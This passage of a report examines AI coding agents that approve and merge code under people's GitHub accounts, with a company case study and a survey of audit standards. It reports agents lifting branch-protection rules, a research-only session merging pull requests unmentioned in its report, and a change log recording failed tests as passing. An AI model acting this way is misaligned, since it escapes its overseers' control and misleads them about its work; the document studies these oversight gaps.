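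If the script had merged at 10:20, neither condition would have been met. The only approval would have been for version A, and the test on B would still have been running, so its pass at 10:22 would have come too late to count. If somebody had rerun the test at 10:23 and it had failed, the 10:22 pass would not count either.

The property is slightly stricter than GitHub's rule, which also allows a merge if the required check was skipped or ended as "neutral". No required check in the study had either result.

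PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026), an agent that takes approved changes to the machine-learning library through their final tests, also ties a maintainer's approval to the exact state of the code and the text visible on the page when the approval was given. It stops if anything arrives later from an untrusted source. At Bashi AI, a quarter of the pull requests merged after 28 September lost at least one approval because a later commit changed them.

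In the setup period, only 103 of 391 merges had the property. The tests had passed on the merged version in 379 cases, so what most of the merges lacked was an approval. The share rose to 41 of 59 in the transition, and in the enforced period all 263 merges into the main branch had the property. (These counts leave out the dependency bot's updates.)

A branch where GitHub enforces both conditions should get a perfect score. The recomputation is more useful for finding merges that the enforcement missed. It took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub for the whole repository, so a team could run it regularly.

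### 71 approvals with an unknown decider

Of the 263 merges, 192 had a valid approval from one of the engineers' accounts. The other 71 had a valid approval only from the lead's account. To find out who had submitted those approvals, Manji searched the transcripts for approval commands and matched each to the event that followed on GitHub. From 28 September on, the lead's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent session submitted the approval each time.

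Manji checked 15 of these matches by hand and found no errors. By the Wilson method used earlier, that result is consistent with an error rate of up to 20 per cent, which would still leave more than 50 of the 71. Manji also confirms that submitting approvals through an agent was the intended way of working.

In 57 of the 71 cases, the code change also carried traces of an agent. One agent had worked on the code and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one developer approving a colleague's work.

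A person may have made the decision in some or all of these 71 cases. Suppose the lead reads the invoice fix, decides that it is sound and tells a session to approve it. The next day the lead is busy and tells the session to review whatever comes in and approve anything that has no faults. A person decided in the first case and an agent in the second, but GitHub records both approvals the same way. Manji did both at Bashi AI and kept no record of which approvals were which, so a person could have decided any number of the 71, from none to all.

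The transcripts show the agent's own review of the code but not whether Manji read it, so they do not settle this. Searching for messages in which Manji told a session to approve a particular pull request might have narrowed the range, but Manji reports no such search. Even a clear instruction to approve would not prove that Manji had looked at the change.

Chung and Hassan had the same problem with the 21 merges in public repositories that an automated account performed without a recorded review. They expected data on each repository's protection rules and merge settings to resolve such cases. Manji had the settings as they stood in October, along with thousands of transcripts, and still could not tell who had decided.

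The merges at Bashi AI also show that most merges under a person's account can be the work of agents. From 28 September on, the lead's account performed 317 merges, and agents triggered 310 of them through commands, scripts or auto-merge requests. Chung and Hassan treat an ordinary user account as a person, so they would have counted all 317 as human merges. Agents could therefore have performed many of the 99.8 per cent of merges that Chung and Hassan found came from people's accounts.

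The 27 per cent figure (71 of 263 pull requests) mostly reflects how the team divided its work. The lead's agents opened 185 of the pull requests, and the engineers' accounts approved those. The engineers' accounts opened the other 78, and 71 of those (91 per cent) had a valid approval only from the lead's account. If the engineers had opened more of the pull requests, the overall share would probably have been higher, so it is a poor guide to what other companies would find.

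The 192 merges with an engineer's approval don't prove that a person decided either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and one engineer reported using agents to review code.

### Where the control did not reach

Agents could change the branch protection settings because the lead's account had administrator rights. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and nine pull requests were merged without approval before that session restored the rule. During the transition, scripts suspended the rule for individual merges and restored it immediately afterwards, in one case after ten seconds. Most of these merges happened during a security repair that the team had logged as an emergency.

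During the transition, 17 merges into the main and production branches broke the company's rule. Thirteen received approval afterwards and four never did. Anyone who looked at the settings between two such merges would have seen the rule in force, because GitHub's settings page shows only the current state. Bashi AI's GitHub plan did not include programmatic access to the log of past changes, so Manji had to reconstruct the changes from the transcripts and the team's own change log.

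A second gap arose on 1 October, when a script checked a summary of pull request status instead of the result of the required test, and merged four pull requests as having passed. Three had failed the test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. Branch protection would normally have blocked these merges, but the rule was suspended for the emergency. The change log recorded all four as passing, which would have misled an auditor who relied on it. The script now reads the result of the required test.

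The third gap was on branches that the rule did not cover. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the one below. On 14 October, an engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged the upper seven downwards, one into the next, in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so six of the seven were merged on the approval of an earlier version. The tests on those six new versions did not start until 8 to 11 minutes later, and all passed.

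These seven merges broke no rule, because they went into working branches, not the main branch. The combined change, of 1,325 lines in 56 files, reached the main branch through the last pull request. The main branch's protection worked as intended. GitHub had dismissed that pull request's old approval, so the engineer had to approve the new version and the test had to pass before the merge. But GitHub's history attributes the seven merges to the technical lead, although an agent planned and carried them out. It also doesn't record whether the engineer studied the combined change as closely as its eight parts.

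### What the engineers read

Manji asked the two engineers to rate the statement that they read and understand every changed line when they review. One gave it 3 out of 5 and the other 4. The first engineer explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

This engineer has agents read the changes line by line, run the tests, confirm that the code has not changed since the last approval and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings against real data, decides whether to block the change and reads the exact text of the review before posting it. The second engineer checks the tests that an agent wrote and looks for unnecessary complexity.

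By this account, a person still decides in the first engineer's reviews, even though agents do much of the reading. But someone who checks an agent's findings may miss what the agent missed. Both engineers thought review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code. In one case, a test that had passed in the automated checks failed three of the five times the first engineer ran it.

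The same kind of approval can represent very different amounts of work. When an update from the main branch cancelled an approval without altering the proposed change, reapproving the change took the first engineer "close to zero effort". GitHub dismissed 106 approvals after 28 September, 29 of them because of such updates.

An approval record can also leave out the reviewer's conditions. The first engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix. A person had made a decision in each case, but it was conditional, and GitHub has no conditional approval. Manji advises reviewers who have a condition to request changes instead, because GitHub can block a merge when a reviewer has requested changes.

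Neither engineer was confident that they knew when an agent had prepared a colleague's pull request. They rated their knowledge 2 and 3 out of 5. The first said an agent's involvement made no difference to how they reviewed the change.

The survey has only two answers, both from people Manji manages, so it cannot show how engineers in general review agents' work. The two engineers may also have described their habits too favourably, or held back criticism of a process their manager had designed. The survey is still useful as an example of what an approval can leave out.

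### How far to trust the study

Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to report and wrote the paper with Claude's help. Even so, Manji had little reason to invent the main findings, because they are unflattering to a company that was about to face an audit. Such close involvement would be a serious weakness if the study had praised the company's controls.

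The result most favourable to the company, the perfect score in the enforced period, comes from GitHub's own records. As Manji suggests, another engineer could check it by rerunning the scripts, but outsiders can't because the repository and transcripts are private. Manji plans to release the scripts and summary tables.

The history of the protection settings is less certain because it depends partly on the change log that agents had helped write and that had recorded failed tests as passing. The transcripts would also not include any change that someone made on GitHub's website. A short suspension of the rule could therefore have gone unnoticed, but the recomputation would still have shown any merge without a valid approval.

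One company is enough to show that GitHub's approval records can fail to distinguish a person's decision from an agent's. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need transcripts from many companies, and they would have to arrange in advance to keep them because Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days by default. No auditor has assessed Bashi AI's evidence. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

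### Giving agents their own accounts

The most obvious remedy is to stop agents from using people's accounts. CodeCrew's *GitHub App for AI coding agents* describes a tool that gives each agent its own GitHub App, a separate identity with its own permissions. Each identity's name ends in "[bot]", and each session gets a token that expires within an hour. CodeCrew's maker says that many teams run every agent on one person's token. The tool itself also runs agents under the user's login until the user adds separate identities.

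GitHub already keeps more detailed records for its own agent. Each commit by Copilot's coding agent names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. It also links to the session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a company-wide log that identifies agents' actions, along with the session and the person who initiated it. Only enterprise account owners can use this log, which goes back 180 days. An agent that works under a developer's login would not appear there as Copilot.

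At Bashi AI, separate accounts would have shown at once that an agent had submitted the 71 approvals, but not whether it was passing on the lead's decision or making its own. The log field naming the person who initiated an action has the same limit, because someone who starts an agent has not necessarily agreed to everything it later does.

Separate accounts can even make it easier to merge without a person, because two agents with two accounts can satisfy a rule that requires only an approval from a different account. CodeCrew shows a real pull request in which one agent wrote the code, and another asked for changes and then approved the fix. It limits this risk by giving its reviewing agent no write access by default, since GitHub counts approvals only from accounts with write access. But an agent that writes code normally needs write access to push its work, so its approval of another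 agent's change could count.

When an agent has its own account, the person who started it counts as "someone other than the author" and could approve the work they asked for. GitHub does not count the requester's approval for Copilot's work, but a team that uses another company's agent should check whether a similar rule applies.

### Counting only named people's approvals

Manji therefore proposes, as a second step, that the rule count only approvals from named people. A team can do this by listing those people in the CODEOWNERS file as owners of all the code and requiring an owner's approval for every merge. Agents can still comment and submit reviews, but their approvals do not satisfy the rule.

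According to GitHub's *About code owners*, any one of the owners that the CODEOWNERS file lists for a file can approve changes to it, and anyone with write access can approve changes in a folder that has no owner. GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax and ignores the whole CODEOWNERS file if it is too large, so a mistake can remove the protection without anyone noticing. Anyone with write access can also propose changes to the CODEOWNERS file, so it needs an owner of its own. But GitHub reads it from the branch that would receive the change, so an agent cannot use a pull request to choose its own approver.

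Teams can also choose to count approvals from agents. Extra CODEOWNERS's *Why use an extra check?* notes that GitHub's documentation lists people and teams as possible code owners but does not mention apps. The tool adds a separate check that can accept an app's approval for chosen changes, such as routine dependency updates. This is reasonable for low-risk files, but someone who sees only people's names in the CODEOWNERS file could wrongly assume that a person approves every change.

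Listing the technical lead in the file would not by itself have changed the result at Bashi AI, because an agent using the lead's login could still have approved all 71 changes. The rule works only if no agent can use a listed person's credentials, which is harder to ensure when agents run on the same computer and in the same browser or terminal as their user. Manji argues that the record of a decision should come through a channel the agent cannot use, because an agent could write any other record itself.

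Even then, an approval would show only that a person had agreed, not how much they had read, so Manji suggests that a team write down what an approval should mean. At Bashi AI, according to the first engineer, it means that a person has checked the agents' findings and accepted the change.

### Keeping agents away from the settings

None of these rules holds if agents keep administrator rights. A team can apply GitHub's rules to administrators too, but an administrator can switch that setting off, as agents did at Bashi AI. The agents' accounts therefore must not have administrator rights, and a person has to make any change to the settings.

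Instructions are a poor substitute for technical enforcement. In August, a session at Bashi AI that was supposed to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Manji found out through a routine query because the session's report had not mentioned them. Of the 45 standing corrections that the team wrote for its agents in September and October, only three were enforced by a technical mechanism and seven were partly enforced. The other 35 were only text, which a later session would not see unless someone gave it the file.

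The test results need protection as well. According to GitHub, anyone with write access, including an automated tool, can set the status of a check. An agent with write access could therefore mark a check as passed without running it, unless the team accepts results only from a particular app.

During the emergency at Bashi AI, agents could suspend the rule whenever it held up an urgent fix. If agents lost that right, a person would have to be available to suspend it. The team would also have to log who changed a setting and why, but with few such changes it could review each one.

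Manji had not tested most of these remedies. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using the lead's account, and the company's working branches were still unprotected. The company planned to give the agents their own identities before its audit and to tell the auditor that agents had submitted approvals in the lead's name.

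## Do audit standards and laws require a human reviewer?

Most of the main rules on software changes do not require a person to review each change. The clearest exception is SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering, whose top source-code level requires two people to agree to a change. The US rules on financial reporting, the EU's resilience rules for finance and SOC 2 require a controlled process and expect some separation between whoever makes a change and whoever approves it. The payment-card standard accepts automated code review.

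### SOC 2

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, publishes the SOC 2 criteria, which licensed accountants use to examine a company's controls. Under the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), a company meets CC8.1, the criterion on change management, if it "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to meet its objectives. AICPA adds points of focus to each criterion, which describe what a good control usually includes. The one on approval reads, "A process is in place to approve system changes prior to implementation". Neither passage specifies who or what must approve changes, and Manji also reads CC8.1 as not requiring review by two people.

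Other points of focus do mention people. One is for "competent personnel with sufficient authority" to perform controls. That doesn't necessarily rule out an AI approver, because another is for companies to consider "both manual and automated controls", so a person can't be meant to carry out every control. The two are consistent if a competent person is responsible for the AI approver without having to approve each change.

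Separation of duties is harder for an AI approver to satisfy. AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022, and *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the audit firm Wolf & Company, explains that the revision is meant to ensure "no one can approve or test their own work". Wolf & Company calls the revised points requirements, but EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) reports that the criteria themselves did not change and that a company need not meet every point of focus. EY is relaying AICPA's own position, so it is the better source on the points' formal status. AICPA also accepts "alternative control activities" where separating duties is not practical. A three-person startup could make a stronger case for that exception than a company with hundreds of engineers.

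The criteria also include authorising a change before development begins. An engineer who asks an agent for a fix has arguably authorised that change. An agent that finds and repairs a fault unprompted would need a standing policy that authorises such work.

AICPA's *Mapping* (2023) calls the criteria "outcome-based". Each company designs its own controls, and the auditor tests whether they are suitable and whether the company followed them. If a company's written control requires approval by a second engineer, an AI approval violates that control even though CC8.1 does not forbid it. The company has to rewrite the control before the AI starts approving changes. It may also have to change the software that collects its audit evidence. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, RK asks other users of the compliance software Vanta how to stop its test for pull request approvals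 from flagging automated merges as failures.

A company that wants AI to review code may have to do more than replace "engineer" with "AI" in its review control. Kosli's control required a peer other than the author to review each change, and an AI reviewer could meet that requirement as written. Staff then found that the control depended on unwritten assumptions, such as that the reviewer reads the whole change. One 715-line pull request went through six rounds of AI review, and later rounds still found problems that had been there since the first round. An auditor who saw only the final approval would not know whether a seventh round would have found more.

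AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds points of focus on subjects including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and the risks of automated decisions. The additions could affect how auditors examine an AI approver, since a hidden instruction in a pull request is a form of prompt manipulation. AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If approved, the new criteria would apply to audits starting on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could adopt them earlier.

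### What companies report about their auditors

Before expanding AI approval, Intercom worked with its auditor, Schellman, "to confirm" that the process and its evidence met the company's compliance frameworks, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 (security) and ISO 42001 (AI management). For each AI-approved change, Intercom keeps the review comments, the approval decision, the test results and a record of the merge. It argues that an auditor gets the same evidence whether a person or an AI approved the change.

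This is the strongest public sign that an auditor might accept AI approval, but it comes from Intercom rather than Schellman. Intercom describes the purpose of the work but doesn't quote Schellman's conclusion or name an audit report that covers a period when AI approved changes.

Phamous and colleagues write that Vercel stayed compliant with SOC 2 throughout its experiment. One of them, Taylor, is the company's head of governance, risk and compliance and helped design the risk classifier. They argue that compliance frameworks require "a well-defined change management program, not specifically manual peer review". The text of CC8.1 supports this claim, but the claim does not hold for SLSA. They do not report an auditor's opinion of the new process. A SOC 2 Type II report covers how controls worked over a period, usually several months to a year, so a full audit of the new process may not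 have been finished when they published in April 2026.

North gives the most detailed account of preparing for an audit. Before the backup company Rewind let its bot approve anything, it wrote a document that matches each relevant control to a feature of the bot and to evidence an auditor can request. It also assessed thirteen ways the system could fail, including a malicious change, stolen credentials and a model upgrade that worsens the bot's judgement without anyone noticing. Rewind itself rated all thirteen risks as low or minimal with its safeguards in place.

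Rewind interprets separation of duties to allow its bot to be the second party when an engineer wrote the change. When an agent wrote it, a person has to merge it and becomes accountable for it. That person must decide whether to ship the change but doesn't have to read the code.

Auditors have published less. Schellman (2026) announced that it had become the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, a security and reliability standard for AI agents. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that AICPA has since partnered with the company behind AIUC-1 to offer a certification of the business risks of AI systems and agents. A certificate of an agent's reliability would be useful evidence, but it would not settle whether the agent's approval satisfies a company's change control. KPMG says auditors and companies need to understand when AI used in development or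 in operating controls matters to a SOC examination. No auditor or standard-setter appears to have stated publicly whether an AI's approval can be the only approval under SOC 2.

### The payment-card standard

Companies that handle card payments must follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card industry enforces through contracts. Under requirement 6.2.3, they must review custom software for security weaknesses before release. According to a note in the copy of the standard on the website WithPCI, these reviews may use "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both". In the same copy, requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only "if manual code reviews are performed". "Individuals other than the originating code author" must then do the review, and management must approve the change before release.

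The standard is therefore stricter about who takes part in a manual review than in an automated one, which need not involve anyone. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains that "management" can mean a person formally accountable for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manual review can involve three people. The wording is the same in the current version, 4.0.1, in which PCI SSC, the council that publishes the standard, added no requirements.

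An AI reviewer seems to count as automated under PCI DSS, since no individual reads the code. But the standard was probably written with scanning tools in mind, which apply known rules and give the same result each time. *Code Reviews*, from the payment-security firm SecurityMetrics, is stricter than the current standard and says that even an automated review must come from "someone other than the original author". In 2022, SecurityMetrics named automated tooling as an acceptable reviewer, alongside staff and third parties. On SecurityMetrics' reading, an AI could review a person's code, but an agent could not review its own. *Code Reviews* still uses the requirement's number from an older version of PCI DSS, in which the independence rule covered all reviews.

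PCI DSS also has a general rule that changes to live systems need documented approval by "authorized parties". The standard does not restrict that phrase to people, so a company could try to authorise an AI, but an assessor might not accept that.

### US financial reporting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed in the US to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year. It does not mention code review, but auditors check how a company controls changes to the programs its accounts rely on, because a fault in a billing system, for example, can make reported revenue wrong.

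Most companies use the COSO framework for this assessment. AICPA took its wording on separation of duties from COSO, including the exception for alternative controls, so US financial reporting is as flexible on this point as SOC 2. The Act does require the chief executive and the finance chief to personally certify the company's reports. According to tianpan.co (2026), COSO published guidance in February 2026 that extends its framework to AI-driven change management. That would confirm that companies need controls over such changes, but not that an AI may approve them.

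An AI approver also complicates the auditor's testing. The US auditing standard lets auditors do less repeat testing of a fully automated control, because a program that has not changed should keep working the same way. But a language model can give different answers about the same change, and a new version of the model may behave differently. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the AICPA's new guidance covers how AI differs from standard automation and how that difference may affect an auditor's assessment of risk.

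Rewind's design reduces this problem because an ordinary program makes the final decision based on the AI reviewers' findings. An auditor could test that program like any other, but would still have to sample the findings to see whether the AI missed anything.

Several agents can also appear more independent of each other than they are. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* asks whether companies check separation of duties across a whole chain of actions or only for each account. If one agent writes a change, another approves it and a third releases it, each account has only one duty, but an engineer who can instruct all three controls the whole chain. Meta doesn't face this question for code subject to the financial-reporting law, because people review all of it.

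### The EU's resilience rules for finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It requires that changes to their systems be "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". A more detailed regulation, 2024/1774, requires firms to ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and carry them out. It also requires source code reviews that include two kinds of testing that automated tools can do: static testing, which examines code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it.

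Neither text requires the approver to be a person. The independence rule is still stricter than its US counterpart, because it has no general exception for when separation is impractical. A "function" here is a role within the firm. An AI approver run by a separate risk team might be independent of the developers and their agents. But if the development team also controls the approver's instructions, it is hard to call the two functions independent, even if each agent has its own account.

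### SLSA's two-person rule

Version 1.2 of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) defines four levels of control over source code. The first three cover version control, a reliable history and technical rules that the system enforces continuously, so a team with AI approvers could reach them. The fourth requires two "trusted persons" to agree to each change to a protected branch.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human the organisation has authorised, and calls authorised automation a "trusted robot". An AI reviewer therefore can't be one of the two people the rule requires. The rule is meant to stop one malicious person, or an attacker with one stolen account, from changing the software alone. A company may follow SLSA because a customer asks it to, but no general law requires it.

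### What the EU AI Act's human-oversight duty covers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Companies that use such systems must assign this oversight to competent people. The duty depends on a system's purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes biometric identification, exam marking, hiring, consumer credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure, but not writing or approving ordinary software.

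A coding tool can still fall under the Act. For instance, it may be high-risk if an employer uses it to evaluate engineers' performance, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers monitoring and evaluating workers.

The software an agent changes may also be a high-risk system. For a consumer credit-scoring program, Article 14 covers human oversight of the scoring, not review of each code change. The program's maker must also have procedures for managing modifications, but the Act doesn't require a person to approve each one. By contrast, the Act explicitly requires that at least two people normally confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it.

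### An agent changes a payment page

Suppose a payment company has an EU licence and shares listed in the US. Its payment page shows the wrong total on small screens. An agent writes a fix that also loads a new script from an outside supplier. A second session of the same agent reviews the fix for security faults and approves it through its own account. The first session then merges it, and the page goes live automatically.

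The tests passed, GitHub recorded each step, and the company's written policy allows AI to approve changes like this one. No person looked at the fix, and nobody added the new script to the company's inventory.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | Probably met | The company followed a documented process, but an auditor may doubt that two sessions of one agent are separate |
| PCI DSS, code review | Probably met | The standard allows automated review, though SecurityMetrics would still want a reviewer other than the author |
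| PCI DSS, manual review | Does not apply | No person reviewed the code |
| PCI DSS, change approval | Unclear | An assessor would have to accept the agent as an authorised party |
| PCI DSS, scripts on payment pages | Broken | Companies must keep an inventory of these scripts with a written reason for each |
| US financial reporting | Unclear | It depends on whether the change could affect the accounts and what other controls would catch an error |
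| EU resilience rules for finance | Probably broken | The same agent carried out the change and approved it |
| SLSA, level 4 | Broken, if the company claims this level | No trusted person agreed to the change |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Does not apply | Approving ordinary software is not a high-risk use |

The agent could have corrected the clearest breach of PCI DSS by adding the script to the inventory, along with a reason for it. A human reviewer might have caught the omission, but so might an automated check that compares the page with the inventory.

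Using another company's model as the reviewer would make the approval more independent, but might not satisfy the EU rules if the same team controlled both agents. A human approver from outside that team would come closer to satisfying them. SLSA's top level would still require a second person besides that approver, because the agent that wrote the fix doesn't count as one.

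## What can someone outside the firm observe?

An outsider can often learn that a company lets AI approve code, because public repositories record approvals and some companies write about the practice. Outsiders usually learn which agents hold production credentials only after an accident. No public source lists a company's current permissions, so customers, researchers, journalists and regulators have to combine several incomplete sources. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

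| Source | Permission it can reveal | Delay | How it can mislead | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public repositories | Approval and merging | Minutes | The account may not show who decided | Companies with private code |
| Company engineering posts | Mostly approval | Weeks to months | The company picks the figure and what it is a share of | Companies that publish nothing |
| Product settings and documentation | What a product allows | Days | A customer may never switch the feature on | Companies that build their own tools |
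| Audit reports | Approval and deployment | Months to over a year | "Approved" may not specify by whom | Companies without audits, and readers who aren't customers |
| Incident reports | Mostly production write access | Hours to months after the harm | First accounts may be wrong | Agents that have done no known harm |
| Court filings | Any | Often years | Each side selects its evidence | Disputes that settle or never reach court |
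| Securities filings | Rarely more than a general risk | Up to a year | Standard warnings may describe no actual practice | Companies that don't have to file |
| Job advertisements | A plan to grant a permission | May come before the grant | The company may drop the plan | Companies that use existing staff |
| Staff accounts | Any | Days to years | One team's habits may differ from the company's | Staff who fear for their jobs |
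| Data held by platforms and agent makers | Approval, merging and some commands | None for the holder, months for everyone else | An account may not show who controls it | Work done on other systems |

Audit reports are the most useful of these to a customer, who can usually get one by signing a confidentiality agreement. The relevant passage is the description of the change control. The wording "a second engineer approves each change" rules out an AI approver, at least on paper, but "changes are approved before release" doesn't. A customer can also ask the firm, though the answer may not resolve the question. When a reader asked PostHog, which makes analytics tools for software developers, how its AI approvals fit with SOC 2, the reply described the changes that the AI isn't allowed to approve but didn't mention an auditor's opinion. Another commenter claimed that SOC 2 requires two humans,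 but the criteria don't require this.

### When a company's own pages disagree

PostHog has published more about its approval agent, StampHog, than most companies have about theirs, but its pages give different figures for the share of pull requests StampHog approves. *10,000 PRs a month is easy* reports that it approves 20 per cent of the company's pull requests. *Stop being the code review bottleneck* puts the share at roughly one in three of those merged into the main repository, and reports 1,600 approvals in the previous month. The company merged 4,868 pull requests in June 2026. At that volume, 20 per cent would be about 970 approvals and 1,600 would be 33 per cent, so rounding can't explain the gap. The two figures may cover different months or different repositories.

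A customer who read only the company handbook would get a third impression, because PostHog's *How we review PRs* still states that almost all pull requests need a review from another engineer. This may not have been intended to mislead, since handbooks go out of date when practice changes quickly. Toolmakers' statements go out of date too. GitHub promised in the subtitle of *Code review in the age of AI* that developers would "always own the merge button", but has since released a feature that lets an agent merge.

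Documentation is more reliable as a guide to what to look for. The coding tool Cursor has approval agents that read their rules from files named APPROVAL_POLICY.md, according to a copy of its documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026). Anyone can search public repositories for that name. A match shows that somebody wrote a policy for an AI approver, though the team may not have turned the approver on.

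Staff sometimes describe their firm's practices on their own sites. The developer kurtextrem writes that an AI approves very-low-risk and low-risk pull requests at work, and that the team gets a Slack message after each merge. One colleague has an agent split changes so that the AI can approve the part that only moves code around. A company's official description of its review policy would probably omit that habit, even though it affects how much code people read.

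### Reading one pull request

The public record of a single change shows how far an outsider can get without help from the company. On 14 July 2026 a PostHog developer proposed a feature for sending an agent custom instructions about a review comment. The pull request, MattPua (2026), in *feat(code-review): add custom PR comment chat*, has these entries:

| Entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
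|---|---|---|
| Author: MattPua, a member of the organisation | This account opened the pull request | Whether the person wrote or read the code |
| "Generated-By: PostHog Code" and a task number, in the description and the second commit | The change carries the mark of PostHog's coding agent | How much the person edited, since anyone can add or remove such a line |
| A list of test commands and a screen recording | Someone or something attached them | Whether the author ran the tests or watched the feature work |
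| "Stamphog" label, added from MattPua's account | The account asked for an AI approval | Whether a person or an agent added it |
| Approval by github-actions | An automated workflow approved the first version | Which model, if any, made the decision |
| Comment by Greptile, a separate AI reviewer | A second tool examined the change | Whether a person considered its objection |
| Dismissal of the approval at 17:44 | New code cancelled the approval, and the message names StampHog | Who decided to change the code |
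| Second review by github-actions | The workflow reviewed the new version and praised it | Whether this review was a formal approval |
| 28 checks passed | The automated jobs succeeded | Whether any of them tested the new feature properly |
| Merged by trunk-io | A bot performed the merge | Who told the bot to merge |
| "1 participant" | No second person's account took part on the page | Whether colleagues discussed the change elsewhere |

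The dismissal message is the most informative entry because it ties the first approval to StampHog. The account github-actions belongs to GitHub's workflow service, and any workflow can post through it, so the account name does not identify an AI reviewer. A researcher who counted approvals by looking for accounts named after AI products would miss this approval.

The text of StampHog's second review is favourable and explains that the new code fixes the fault Greptile had found, but a reviewer can praise a change without approving it. GitHub stores the verdict separately from the text, and anyone can request it through GitHub's programming interface. There is also indirect evidence of an approval, since PostHog requires one on every pull request and GitHub does not let authors approve their own. If PostHog's rule applied in this repository and nobody bypassed it, the second review must have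 been the approval, because no other person took part.

The page is therefore fairly strong evidence that an agent generated at least part of this change, an AI reviewed it and a bot merged it, all within 69 minutes of the author marking it as ready. The page shows no sign of a second person's involvement, but someone may still have read the code. The author may have gone through every line, and the description includes an informal remark about wanting the feature, which reads as if a person wrote it.

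One page also can't show how often this happens. The change probably isn't counted in the one-in-three figure, because it went into a branch called "main", whereas PostHog's links to its main repository use a branch called "master".

Anyone who can read a public repository on GitHub can see its active rulesets, which may include the number of approvals a merge needs. But only people who can edit those rules can see which accounts may bypass them, so an outsider can't tell from the settings whether an agent is exempt.

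### 2,500 hours of reading

Where the code is private, the number of merges may be the only evidence. Anthropic reports over 30,000 merges a day as of September. Suppose one person spends five minutes reading each change:

30,000 × 5 minutes = 150,000 minutes = 2,500 hours

At eight hours a day, this would occupy about 312 people who did nothing else. It seems unlikely that a company would employ so many full-time readers, but the work could be spread over many more people. If *N* people each read for *h* hours a day, they can cover a share

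*s* = 60*hN*/(*Mt*)

of *M* merges that take *t* minutes each. A thousand engineers who each read for an hour a day could cover 60,000/150,000, or 40 per cent. With 2,500 engineers, they could read everything. So the calculation can rule out human reading of every change only in combination with the number of reviewers and the time they have, which outsiders seldom know.

The other inputs are uncertain too. The figure of 30,000 merges is close to a one-day peak. On an ordinary day in early September, with about 17,000 merges, the same reading time per change would take 177 full-time people. At the peak, 31 people would be enough if they spent 30 seconds on each change, though that is probably too short to count as reading. If they spent 15 minutes on each, it would take about 940 people.

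One review may also cover many merges. If a person approves a script that makes the same edit in 2,000 places, and each edit merges separately, a five-minute review could cover all 2,000 merges. Anthropic says it built new ways of "managing and landing large amounts of reviewed code", which could include batches of this kind. The phrase leaves open whether people or AI reviewed the code.

The growth in merges is better evidence than their number on any one day. In May, at 2,500 merges a day, spending five minutes reviewing each would have taken 208 hours. The same 208 hours spread over 17,000 merges leaves 44 seconds each. Unless the total time spent on reading rose nearly sevenfold, people must have read a smaller share of the changes or read them faster, or one review must have covered more merges. This argument doesn't depend on the headcount, but it can't show which changes went unread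 or whether an AI had permission to approve them. Statements by Anthropic's own staff are better evidence than the arithmetic, and they show that some changes are merged without human review.

A small number of merges doesn't show that people review every change. PostHog's 4,868 merges in June come to about 221 per working day. Reading each for five minutes would take just over 18 hours a day, which is full-time work for little more than two people. The company could easily have had people read everything, but it chose to let an AI approve many of the changes.

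### Why production credentials stay hidden

Outsiders can sometimes see merges, because version control records them and the record may be public. Credentials are harder to observe because they leave no trace until somebody uses them, and then usually only in private logs. Companies also have a good reason to hide their credentials, since a list of the accounts that can change a live database would help an attacker. And a company can't disclose access it doesn't know about. PocketOS, for example, didn't know about such access until its agent found the token.

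Public workflow files show some of what an agent can access. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere* tells reviewers to check whether a workflow gives an AI step a token with write access or lets it reach secrets. An outsider can make the same check in a public repository. Suppose the web shop's workflow passes a secret called PROD_DATABASE_URL to a step that runs an agent. The name suggests access to the live database, but the file shows neither the secret's value nor the permissions it grants, so the access may be read-only. Write access to the repository also doesn't necessarily include write access to production.

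Outsiders can learn from an incident what an agent had permission to do, but only after it has done damage. PocketOS's customers found out what the company's coding agent could access one day after it deleted the database. The delay can be longer, as with the December 2025 AWS outage, which newspapers reported in early 2026. Permissions that have caused no loss remain invisible to outsiders, even if someone had to stop the agent from causing one.

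### Do disclosure laws reach agents used internally?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, covers some internal use of AI but does not require developers to publish a list of what their agents may do. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Vercel, Intercom and PostHog do not train models on that scale, so the law would not apply to their approval agents.

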